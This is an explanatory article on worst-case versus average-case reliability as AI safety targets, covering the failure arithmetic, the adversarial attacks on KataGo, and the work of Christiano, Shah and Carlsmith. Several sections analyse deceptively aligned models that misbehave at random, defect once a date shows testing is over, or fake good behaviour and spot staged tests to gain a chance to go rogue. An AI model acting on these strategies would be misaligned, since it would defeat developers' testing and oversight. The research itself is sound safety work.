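# Worst-case reliability and average-case performance as safety targets for AI

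## Average-case and worst-case targets defined

Average-case performance and worst-case reliability are two standards for judging a machine learning system. Average-case performance is how well a system does in expectation over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Test-set accuracy and a game program's win rate are both estimates of it. A worst-case guarantee is an assurance that a system will not do a specified bad thing on any input in a stated set. Machine learning researchers have mostly pursued average-case performance. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, consider this the wrong target when a single failure could be irreversible. They want assurance that catastrophic behaviour will never, or almost never, occur. It is still an open question whether anyone can obtain that assurance for a neural network, and whether safety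 requires it.

### The two formulas

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Let x be an input, and let L(θ, x) be the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on x. The average-case target is then:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x) ], with x drawn from a distribution D

E is the expectation, the average weighted by how often each input occurs. Nobody knows D exactly, so developers collect a finite sample and minimise the average loss on that. The worst-case target replaces the average with a maximum:

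minimise over θ: max L(θ, x), with x ranging over a set S

The worst-case target depends only on the worst input in S, so improvement on other inputs does not change it. For safety purposes, the loss is often 1 if the behaviour is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The average is then the failure rate, and the maximum is 0 only if the model never fails on S. Honest mistakes and unhelpful answers also score 0 if they are not catastrophic, so a maximum of 0 requires only acceptable behaviour, which is a much weaker standard than perfection.

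The average over any distribution on S cannot exceed the maximum over S. A low maximum therefore guarantees a low average over every such distribution, whereas a low average over D may not carry over to others. Equivalently, the worst-case target is an average-case target in which an opponent picks the distribution after inspecting the model.

S must be wide enough to include the inputs the system will encounter, but not so wide that it includes inputs no system could handle. For image classifiers, S is usually the set of all images within some small distance of a real photograph, and the guarantee can weaken quickly as that distance grows. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that DensePure, a leading method at the time, could certify correct answers for 77.8% of images in a standard collection, meaning that no change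 within the permitted distance would alter those answers. The figure fell to 54.6% when the permitted distance tripled, although changes of that size are still invisible to people. The best classifier on unaltered images scored 91.0%.

The phrase "worst-case AI safety" can also refer to a different subject, preventing the worst outcomes such as vast suffering, as it does in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*.

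### Adversarial training

For most networks and most sets of inputs, nobody can compute the maximum, because there are far too many inputs to check. Developers usually try to approximate it with adversarial training. An adversary, which can be a person or a program, searches for inputs on which the model fails. This search stands in for the "max" in the formula. The developer then does the "minimise" step by training the model on those inputs, usually mixed with ordinary data so that the model keeps its general ability. The adversary searches for failures in the retrained model, and the process repeats until the search stops finding them or the budget runs out.

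The method is now used on large language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and a group of defending models simultaneously. The attacker earns reward for producing a valid failure, for instance through a prompt injection, which is text that diverts a model from its assigned task. The defenders earn reward for resisting and for completing the original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger and more varied attacks. The defenders' robustness on held-out evaluations rose almost steadily over the run. However, that robustness figure is still an average over attacks.

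In general, a search can show that the maximum is high by finding a failure, but if it finds none, either the model has no failures or the adversary was too weak to find them. The FAR.AI essay sorted adversarial defences into those that attackers had broken and those that nobody had yet tried hard to break. In 2023, it reported no known machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. It noted that ordinary software has holes too, but that finding one in a major operating system had become hard, whereas exploiting a machine learning system was often easy.

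### Why an average can miss a catastrophe

An average accounts for catastrophes if the loss function weights them correctly. Suppose a system makes a catastrophic error on one decision in a million, and each such error adds a billion units of loss, while an ordinary mistake adds only a few. Catastrophes then contribute 1,000 units to the expected loss of every decision, far more than ordinary mistakes do. A developer who minimised this average would work on little besides preventing catastrophes.

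Rare catastrophes are hard to measure by sampling. A developer who tests this system on 10,000 random decisions has about a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and will then estimate the average loss from catastrophes as zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, the sample contains exactly one catastrophe and the estimate is 100,000 units, a hundred times too high. Training has the same problem, because it adjusts the parameters in response to losses on the examples it processes, and a failure that never appears in those examples has no effect on the parameters.

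Failures can be missing from a sample for three reasons. They may be rare, even when testing and use draw on the same distribution. The distribution may change between testing and use. Or a person or the model itself may choose when the system fails. The remedies differ, and additional ordinary testing helps only with rarity.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Take rarity alone, and assume that inputs are independent and identically distributed (iid): each comes separately from one unchanging distribution, in testing and in use alike. If a system fails once in a million decisions on average and makes a million decisions, the chance of at least one failure is

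1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

So a failure rate that sounds negligible can make failure more likely than not, and ruling out such a rate takes many tests. If a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly one in 1,000. This is because a system with failure rate p passes all 3,000 tests with probability (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so reaching one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A system with exactly that failure rate would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first million decisions. Statistical methods can estimate rates too low to observe, but they require assumptions beyond a count of clean tests.

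The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger put the question in the form a developer actually faces. Given n steps of acceptable behaviour in training, how likely is at least one unacceptable step among the next m, in use? Let q be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at any one step, and start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n acceptable steps, Bayes's rule multiplies that flat prior by qⁿ, and rescaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives the density (n + 1)qⁿ. For a known q, the chance that the next m steps are all acceptable is q^m. Averaging over the density gives

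∫ (n + 1) qⁿ q^m dq = (n + 1) / (m + n + 1), with q running from 0 to 1

and the chance of at least one failure is what remains:

m / (m + n + 1)

If a model has completed n = 1,000,000 test steps without a failure, its chance of failing at least once in the next m = 10,000 steps is 10,000 / 1,010,001, or about 0.99%. If it takes as many steps in use as in testing, the chance is about one half. Keeping the chance below 1% requires roughly 99 failure-free test steps for every step of use. This is hard to achieve for any product with many users, since they can produce more inputs in a short time than a developer could ever examine.

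The uniform prior is pessimistic, as Hubinger acknowledged. It gives only a millionth of its weight to failure rates below one in a million, where one might hope a carefully built system's rate would lie. Someone with independent reasons to believe the rate is exactly zero could arrive at a far smaller figure, but that figure would depend mostly on those reasons and little on the clean tests.

The risk is much lower when harm requires two failures instead of one. The same calculation then gives m(m − 1) / ((m + n + 1)(m + n)), which in the example is about one in 10,000, roughly the square of the earlier risk. Hubinger found by numerical experiment that when harm requires d failures, the risk is approximately the d-th power of the single-failure risk. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a setting is low-stakes, so that no small number of decisions matters much, or high-stakes, so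 that one or a few can cause irreversible harm.

The iid assumption is strong enough to limit even a model that misbehaves on purpose. Alignment researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because it aims to behave otherwise later. If such a model cannot distinguish testing from use, the best it can do is misbehave at random, at a rate low enough to get through n steps of testing and high enough to misbehave at least once in m steps of use. If q is its probability of behaving well at each step, it would choose q to maximise qⁿ(1 − q^m), which gives q^m = n / (m + n). A model of this kind that survives testing fails in use with probability m / (m + n), almost the same figure as before. In the example, it would survive testing about 37% of the time, and if it did, it would have about a 0.99% chance of misbehaving in use.

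### When the distribution shifts or someone selects the input

These formulas are no longer reliable when inputs in use differ from inputs in testing, a difference called distributional shift. Suppose a system always fails on an unusual class of input that makes up one test input in a million. If that class grows to one input in a hundred in use, the same model fails 10,000 times as often, and a run of 10,000 decisions will contain about a hundred failures. Some shift is unavoidable. For example, a language model in use receives text written later than anything in its training data, and testing on older text can't remove that difference.

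Deliberately selected inputs are a harsher test still, because it no longer matters how rarely an input occurs in normal use. An attacker who knows one input that causes a failure can supply it every time. A deceptively aligned model could produce such failures without an outside attacker. If some feature of the input, such as a date, reveals that testing is over, the model can behave perfectly until that feature appears and then fail.

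### Superhuman Go programs and the adversaries that beat them

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. It is a good test of whether high average performance makes a system reliable, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and are trained entirely to resist an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. KataGo learns by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The team estimated that at 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

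The team trained an adversary from a random starting point by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The first adversary learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The team then repeated the training with a rule that forbade premature passing, which stopped this attack completely.

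The second attack exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and often this estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary wins by steering the game into one kind of position that KataGo misjudges, but it does not play Go well in general and loses to human amateurs.

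A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a playing partner and for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the flaw before. Three years of ordinary games provided a large sample, but from the wrong distribution for finding this flaw.

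KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, began from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but with further training its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, along with two other defences. One was iterated adversarial training, with nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the reliance on neighbourhoods might explain why the program failed to recognise large rings.

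| Defending program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no adversarial training | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo 2022, no adversarial training | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
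| KataGo December 2023, against a new attack without rings | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2024, with further attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of iterated training, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of iterated training, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

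Newly trained adversaries beat every defence, mostly with variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and easy to counter, but the programs had learned to handle only the particular rings they had practised on, not rings in general. The transformer, which its makers judged to play at the level of top humans when given enough search, had the same flaw. This makes the type of network a less likely cause, and self-play training or deep learning in general a more likely one.

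The defences gave some protection. More search weakened several of the attacks. The win rate of the attack that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work. The separate adversary that won 81% of games against the iterated defence at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

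In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later interleaved transformer layers with the usual convolutional ones and cut the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games that Wang's team had provided. The mixed network evidently recognises rings better, but the result may be less encouraging than it looks. The 24 existing games are a fixed attack, and earlier defences also handled fixed attacks. The figure doesn't measure how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

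In ordinary play, the best Go programs are still much stronger than people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. A month later, the former champion Ke Jie claimed on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even while giving the program nine stones. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes no match results, so this is one player's word, though it fits what Wang's team measured in 2022.

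It is uncertain how far the results from Go apply to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argued that Go should be one of the easier cases, since an adversary can only make legal moves and robust play need not weaken ordinary play. In image recognition, there is considerable evidence of a trade-off, and more robust classifiers have tended to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. In 2023 FAR.AI, whose researchers took part in both Go studies, published its subjective odds in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, 45% that it would be solved afterwards and 35% that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe, even if they could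 still cause smaller losses.

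## Christiano's argument that one failure can be too many

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued for a worst-case target in a February 2018 blog post. A powerful machine learning system that fails catastrophically may do irreversible damage before anyone can correct it. An average-case guarantee on the training distribution does not rule this out, because the inputs may change once the system is in use, and a rare failure may barely affect the average. He concluded that developers need to know that a system will never fail too badly, even if it sometimes fails.

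His wider project was prosaic AI alignment, the attempt to align AI built with existing machine learning methods. He thought this might prove impossible, and he considered the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons, though only in combination with unlucky facts about how neural networks behave. He doubted that aligned machine learning would be feasible at all if nobody could solve this problem. He was still hopeful, and most of the post explains why.

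Christiano's 2018 argument is about the worst input to a given model. In *My research methodology*, he instead uses "worst case" to refer to the facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He looks for training methods that would prevent an AI from strategically deceiving its developers however those facts turn out.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Christiano had described the target more formally in 2016. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that the developer is unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A judge can label any transcript, real or made up, as catastrophic or not. A person could judge a weak agent, but judging a powerful one would require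 a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent. The developer can consult the judge freely during training, but the agent has no time to do so when it acts.

The aim is an agent that earns as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. A developer who could consult the judge without limit could achieve this. Before each episode, the developer would search all possible transcripts for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, train the agent on it, and repeat until none remained. This search takes exponential time, so in practice the developer has to use an adversary instead, as in the adversarial training described earlier.

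The judge should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible and within what people could expect it to handle. Otherwise the set S in the worst-case formula would include inputs no system could handle. A commenter noted that this makes the target narrower than it sounds, since it covers only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen.

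### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano narrowed the demand further by distinguishing benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle an unfamiliar situation. Its behaviour may be erratic or may serve an outside attacker, as a security vulnerability can. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. KataGo's losses to the ring attack were benign, because the program was still playing to win but misjudged the position.

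Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Unlike malign failures, they do not systematically push the world away from what people value. He regarded malign failures as an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology, but they seemed to him less likely than benign failures and easier to rule out. He accepted that benign failures could also be an existential risk in high-stakes settings, just as human incompetence could. A guarantee against only malign failures therefore leaves some of the danger to be handled by other precautions.

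The two kinds are not always distinct. Suppose an AI predicts what a person wants, then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A small error in the prediction looks like ordinary incompetence, but the search tends to pick strategies that score well because of the error. The AI then works competently towards something the person does not want. Christiano hoped to make the distinction clearer by training the AI for corrigible behaviour, meaning that it helps people stay in control and correct it, instead of training it to find the best action. He called this hope highly speculative.

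He also assumed that the overseer would be significantly smarter than the model being trained. Developers might get such an overseer through amplification, in which a person or a trusted model works with many AI assistants on pieces of a hard question. The concrete goal is then to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. Christiano suspected that other safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model much smarter than its overseer.

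### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

With adversarial training, one of three families of techniques Christiano discussed, failures may become harder to find faster than the adversary can improve. In his hypothetical example, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year is roughly 2^25 seconds, so a year's search would uncover about 25 failures, and a search a thousand times larger would add only about ten more. If real use amounted to a search a million times larger than the developer's, it would expose about twenty failures that the developer never saw.

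Christiano proposed getting around this by making the adversary's job easier. Amplification could make the adversary more capable, and interpretability tools, which reveal something of a model's internal computation, could guide its search. The adversary could also succeed without producing the conditions for a catastrophe, by showing that the model reasons in a way that would lead to one under those conditions. Hubinger later based a proposal on pseudo-inputs, which describe a class of inputs without giving an example.

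The adversary could instead alter the model's internal activations directly, but then it is hard to tell whether a failure is real. Christiano discussed this with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in December 2021. If a model answers a job advertisement for a robot rebellion on a web page, the overseer can see that the action is bad. But when the adversary has altered the model's activations, the overseer sees an action without knowing what situation the model was responding to. Almost any action is good in some situation, so an adversary with too much freedom can make a safe model appear dangerous.

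Verification means finding a certificate, which is a proof that no input in the set leads to bad behaviour. Such proofs are extremely difficult for large networks, and somebody has to specify what to prove. This is easy for the image classifiers with certified answers, where the property is that the label does not change, but nobody has defined "not catastrophic" as precisely.

Christiano thought developers could make the proofs easier by training the model to be easy to verify, and by proving only an undemanding property that it satisfies with room to spare. He proposed using a slow model of the overseer as the specification, and verifying that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. Developers could build up to a powerful overseer in stages, starting with a trusted model of a weak overseer, amplifying it, verifying a faster model against the result, and amplifying again.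 The first stage still needs a trusted model, so Christiano suggested beginning with a small range of questions, a weak model, or some explicit and simple core of reasoning.

Christiano also considered doing without a written specification. The most direct certificate would list every possible input with evidence that the model behaves well on each, but that list would be impossibly long. A proof system shortens it by considering a larger but more manageable set of imaginary attacks, including some that no real input could carry out. If none of those attacks succeeds, no real input can cause a failure. Developers could imitate this by having a judge assess the imaginary attacks, although the result would be statistical evidence rather than a proof. He told Filan that he saw a continuous range from adversarial training to verification, depending on how much freedom the adversary has to tamper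 with the model.

Transparency means understanding the model's computation well enough to predict when it would fail malignly. Christiano illustrated it with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behavioural tests alone that humans always work faithfully on any problem they are given. If they could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die if they don't, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

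Christiano argued that malign failures are easier to find this way than benign ones. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss on the training data. It does not adjust a part of the network that does nothing on those data, so that part cannot become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use parts of the network that are also active in training, where developers can examine them. Christiano added that the argument was subtle and easy to get wrong.

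People may also be unable to follow the reasoning of a model smarter than they are, and Christiano again relied on amplification to keep the overseer ahead of the model. He was wary of training against whatever the transparency tools revealed, because many rounds of this might remove the failures people can understand and leave the rest. He thought that if developers were at all unsure of their methods and saw one potential catastrophic failure, they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

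### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, supported work on all three techniques but doubted that any of them would deliver a guarantee. In adversarial training, developers have to find every way the system could fail, because missing even one could lead to a catastrophe. With enough help, the adversary might find them all. Shah's main concern was that nobody would know it had, without a strong argument that the search was complete.

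Christiano did not answer this objection in their exchange. In the 2021 interview, he told Filan that the most basic step was to generate hard cases and test a model on them, but that this did not seem sufficient because bad cases can be very hard to find. He thus largely conceded Shah's point for adversarial training that uses ordinary inputs.

In another discussion, Christiano explained how average-case performance might produce something close to a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a testing system searches for an input on which a given model behaves malignly, and it misses such an input 10% of the time. The 10% is the tester's failure rate, not the model's. The tester can repeat the search, and if its misses are independent, the chance that ten attempts all miss is one in ten billion. A critic replied that the tester could do well on average over many models and still fail every time on the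 one that matters. Christiano answered that the tester would train repeatedly on that very model, so its average performance would be measured on that model alone. This works only if the tester is capable of the task. Otherwise, every attempt may miss for the same reason, so repetition would not help, and Christiano agreed that the whole approach would then fail.

Shah called the lack of a specification a deal-breaker for verification unless other methods could supply one. Using verification to pass a guarantee from one model to the next seemed possible in theory but very computationally demanding. Most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, and here each query means running a slow overseer. Christiano replied that if the specification takes only somewhat more computation to run than the model, the computation needed for verification should also rise only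 somewhat. Shah expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training, and the ratio to grow in more complex environments. Christiano thought this need not hold if the task is hard but the property is easy, for example because a random model has it or because every model has a close neighbour that does. Shah accepted that his concern was therefore not a clear obstruction, but neither had an example of a large model verified in this way.

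Shah thought that transparency tools could add safety but not guarantee it, since no one could be sure that they reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. He also read Christiano's argument about active parts of the network as assuming that AI systems would generalise poorly outside their training data. Christiano said he did not assume this and claimed only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training, because training is what makes them intelligent. Shah found this clearer, but it does not address his doubt about the tools.

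### Whether avoiding catastrophe is easy

Much of Christiano's optimism depends on the idea that a capable model can easily avoid catastrophe. Matching people's wishes exactly on every input would be very hard, but it might be much easier never to choose an action carefully designed to break the training process, and many otherwise different models might manage that on all inputs. A system could stay very far from anything irreversible and still do its job. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's two conditions on acceptable behaviour. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward must be good enough, and requiring acceptable behaviour must not make a hard training problem much harder.

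A commenter on the 2016 proposal suggested that training against catastrophes might be unnecessary, because even a modestly capable corrigible agent would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice. Another reader answered that, without some worst-case method, developers might get an agent that only looks corrigible on the training distribution and does something malign afterwards. The first commenter accepted this. Even if an agent knows how to avoid a catastrophe, developers need assurance that it will act on that knowledge.

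Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of Christiano's approach, denied that the property is easy to achieve. He expected almost any detailed design for an intelligent mind to lead towards resisting correction. He therefore thought deference to people would be an unnatural trait for an AI, hard to instil from examples and liable to break as the AI became more capable. He also expected AIs trained by gradient descent to fail in odd ways on inputs that look typical. Christiano replied that developers can correct such failures by retraining when a few errors are tolerable. He said the harder case is a system whose error is to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it.

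Another objection was that when an AI helps with something as large as preventing nuclear war, people cannot separate avoiding catastrophes from the rest of the work. They could divide the task into many small decisions and use voting to handle random errors, but a flaw in the AI's understanding would probably skew many of those decisions in the same direction.

The Go programs continued to have trouble with rings, which is some evidence against the hope that a property will be easy to train because it is easy to describe. However, those failures were benign, and Christiano's claim concerns malign ones. He had also predicted that resisting adversarial examples would take a larger network and more data than being right most of the time, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. The Go experiments don't show how much would be enough.

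### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Christiano turned to the low-stakes setting, the part of alignment that does not need a worst-case guarantee. He defined a setting as low-stakes if all that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain. This excludes any situation in which an AI could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

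In a low-stakes setting, developers do not have to anticipate difficult inputs, because they can train on the decisions that actually arise. When the distribution shifts, the system may perform poorly until it is retrained on the new cases, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. Christiano compared this with a result from online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners that make decisions one after another and update as they go. The result limits the learner's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than some reference model would have done.

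His formal version uses these quantities:

- T is the number of decisions. The AI receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and gives outputs y[1] to y[T].
- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI gives output y at step t and is aligned at every later step.
- ρ (rho) is a bound on how much any one output can matter: the largest possible difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for two outputs y and y′.
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect. Developers can train on all data up to step t before the AI has to decide at step t + k.

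The low-stakes goal is to come within O(ρk√T) of the total utility that an aligned model would achieve, meaning that the shortfall is at most some constant multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted loss per decision shrinks as the AI makes more decisions.

To see why training on individual decisions is enough, let y\*[t] be the output an aligned model would give at step t. Suppose the AI gives its actual output y[t] and is aligned from then on. That is the same course of events as being aligned from step t + 1 onwards, so

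U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1])

Now add up the loss at each step, U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), over all T steps. Each negative term cancels the positive term of the next step, which leaves

U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T])

The total shortfall, meaning the utility of being aligned throughout minus the utility the AI actually achieved, is exactly the sum of the single-step losses. If developers could measure U perfectly, they could train the AI to reduce those losses, and a regret bound would limit their sum. Christiano acknowledged that nobody can compute U, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear. He settled for an AI that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time.

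### When the bound becomes empty

Suppose the missing constant is 1 and each decision has one unit of value at stake, so a million decisions are worth a million units. The table shows the largest shortfall the bound allows under different conditions.

| Most that one decision can matter (ρ) | Delay in decisions (k) | Number of decisions (T) | Bound (ρk√T) | Compared with total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
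| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000 times |

In the first two rows, the bound is informative, and it improves as the AI makes more decisions. In the third, each decision is still minor, but retraining is so slow that 10,000 decisions pass before any correction takes effect. The permitted loss is ten times everything at stake, so the bound rules out no outcome. In the last row, one decision can destroy all the value, and an AI that does so on its first day easily satisfies the bound. Christiano counts a setting as low-stakes when ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

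In the last case, waiting for more decisions does not help in practice. If ρ stayed at a million while the total value kept growing by one unit per decision, the bound would fall below the total only after 100 trillion decisions, and one of those decisions could cause the catastrophe long before then.

The bound also assumes that training continues. Christiano acknowledged that a system that stops learning at release could perform arbitrarily badly afterwards. A questioner asked whether developers could use up the permitted regret during training, leaving little for deployment. Christiano replied that this would take perfect adversarial training to find every mistake the model makes, which brings back the problem that the low-stakes assumption was meant to set aside.

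### Why the proof does not cover neural networks

Theorists have proved a bound of this form for convex losses. A convex loss has a bowl-shaped graph, with no separate valleys where gradient descent could get stuck. The proof relies on the fact that, for such a loss, the parameters gradient descent reaches at each step also minimize a slightly modified loss, which includes a penalty that keeps them from changing too sharply. The proof does not apply to neural networks, because their losses have many valleys and gradient descent may settle in a poor one.

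Christiano expected something similar to hold anyway. If gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also involve showing that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the argument depends on. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with his expectation, and he said he would revise it if others were not. For neural networks, the claim that retraining is enough remains a conjecture, but developers can test it by measuring how quickly errors fall after a shift.

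### What the low-stakes case leaves unsolved

A low-stakes setting can still end in disaster. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people could not understand what the AI was doing, things could get steadily worse without anyone recognising a single step as harmful. Retraining corrects only the errors that the training signal penalises, so the low-stakes problem is to find a good enough objective. The high-stakes problem is to prevent catastrophes that happen too quickly to correct. Christiano began with the low-stakes problem because he could define it precisely and had no equally precise definition of the high-stakes one.

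The division influenced later experimental work. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) interviewed a Redwood Research researcher who described alignment in the same two parts and credited Christiano. Shah liked the low-stakes assumption because it concerns the environment and not the AI, whereas assuming that an AI is already trying to do the right thing takes much of the solution for granted. Christiano agreed, and added that designers cannot use the assumption to excuse a training method that itself creates high stakes. Another commenter objected that although the AI no longer has to generalise to unfamiliar situations in a single leap, the training signal still has to be right in each new situation, so much of the difficulty moves to the training signal.

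One reader later commented on the 2021 post that current techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, and that finding a good objective was therefore mostly a solved problem. The reader did not expect anything close to a formal proof, and noted that many accounts of AI risk now rely on a deceptive AI that changes the world abruptly and irreversibly. This is one person's judgement and cites no experiment. It is most plausible for work that people can check, and has much less support in the case Christiano worried about, where each step looks acceptable and nobody can evaluate the whole. If the reader is right, nearly all the remaining difficulty is in high-stakes settings, where the regret bound does not help.

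### Generalisation without room for mistakes

In 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for the AI developer Anthropic, restated the high-stakes problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real opportunity to go rogue and succeed. Developers cannot safely test what an AI does with such an opportunity, because if the AI fails the test, humans could permanently lose control. They have to train and test the AI on safe inputs, and its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous inputs the first time. The same is true for each new set of dangerous inputs, although earlier successes are some evidence that the method works.

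Under this restatement, dangerous inputs are by definition absent from testing, so a long record of clean tests may provide little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. No number of clean tests can put a statistical limit on the failure rate on those inputs without some further reason to think that behaviour in testing will carry over to them.

Carlsmith also says that a guarantee has to cover only the dangerous inputs an AI will actually meet, not every conceivable one. This shrinks the set S in the worst-case formula to a small part of what an unlimited adversary could search. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) therefore argues that an AI with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". He applies the same reasoning to an AI that could escape and improve itself without limit. If the original, much weaker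 AI reliably refuses to start that process, developers do not need to know how the resulting superintelligence would behave.

Getting something right on the first critical attempt is not always hard. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had it, and engineers managed the moon landing. It is harder with advanced AI. Developers may be unable to tell whether behaviour is good even on safe inputs, or to produce good behaviour when they can tell. They cannot reproduce some future conditions, and safe inputs become scarcer as capabilities grow. For instance, an AI that is extremely good at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to. People also understand little of how these systems work internally, and an AI may try to mislead them.

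In Carlsmith's plan, developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure it is not faking its good behaviour. They then rule out other reasons why it might behave differently on dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that forbid going rogue. He thinks the instructions are comparatively easy, since most reasonable ones already exclude sabotage or a seizure of power. He is most worried about faking. Training has some tolerance for error, since an AI that developers have accidentally rewarded for cheating on a task may never attempt a takeover, but it has almost no tolerance for an AI that behaves well only to gain a dangerous opportunity.

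Developers could try to catch such an AI by staging a fake opportunity to go rogue. Carlsmith does not think they can count on this, because a sufficiently capable AI may recognise the fake and wait for a real one. Like Christiano, he warns that repeated correction may teach an AI to hide its intentions better. He adds that developers are likely to spoil a detection method quickly if they train the AI directly against it, but that the method should remain informative for longer if they use it only to check the results of other training.

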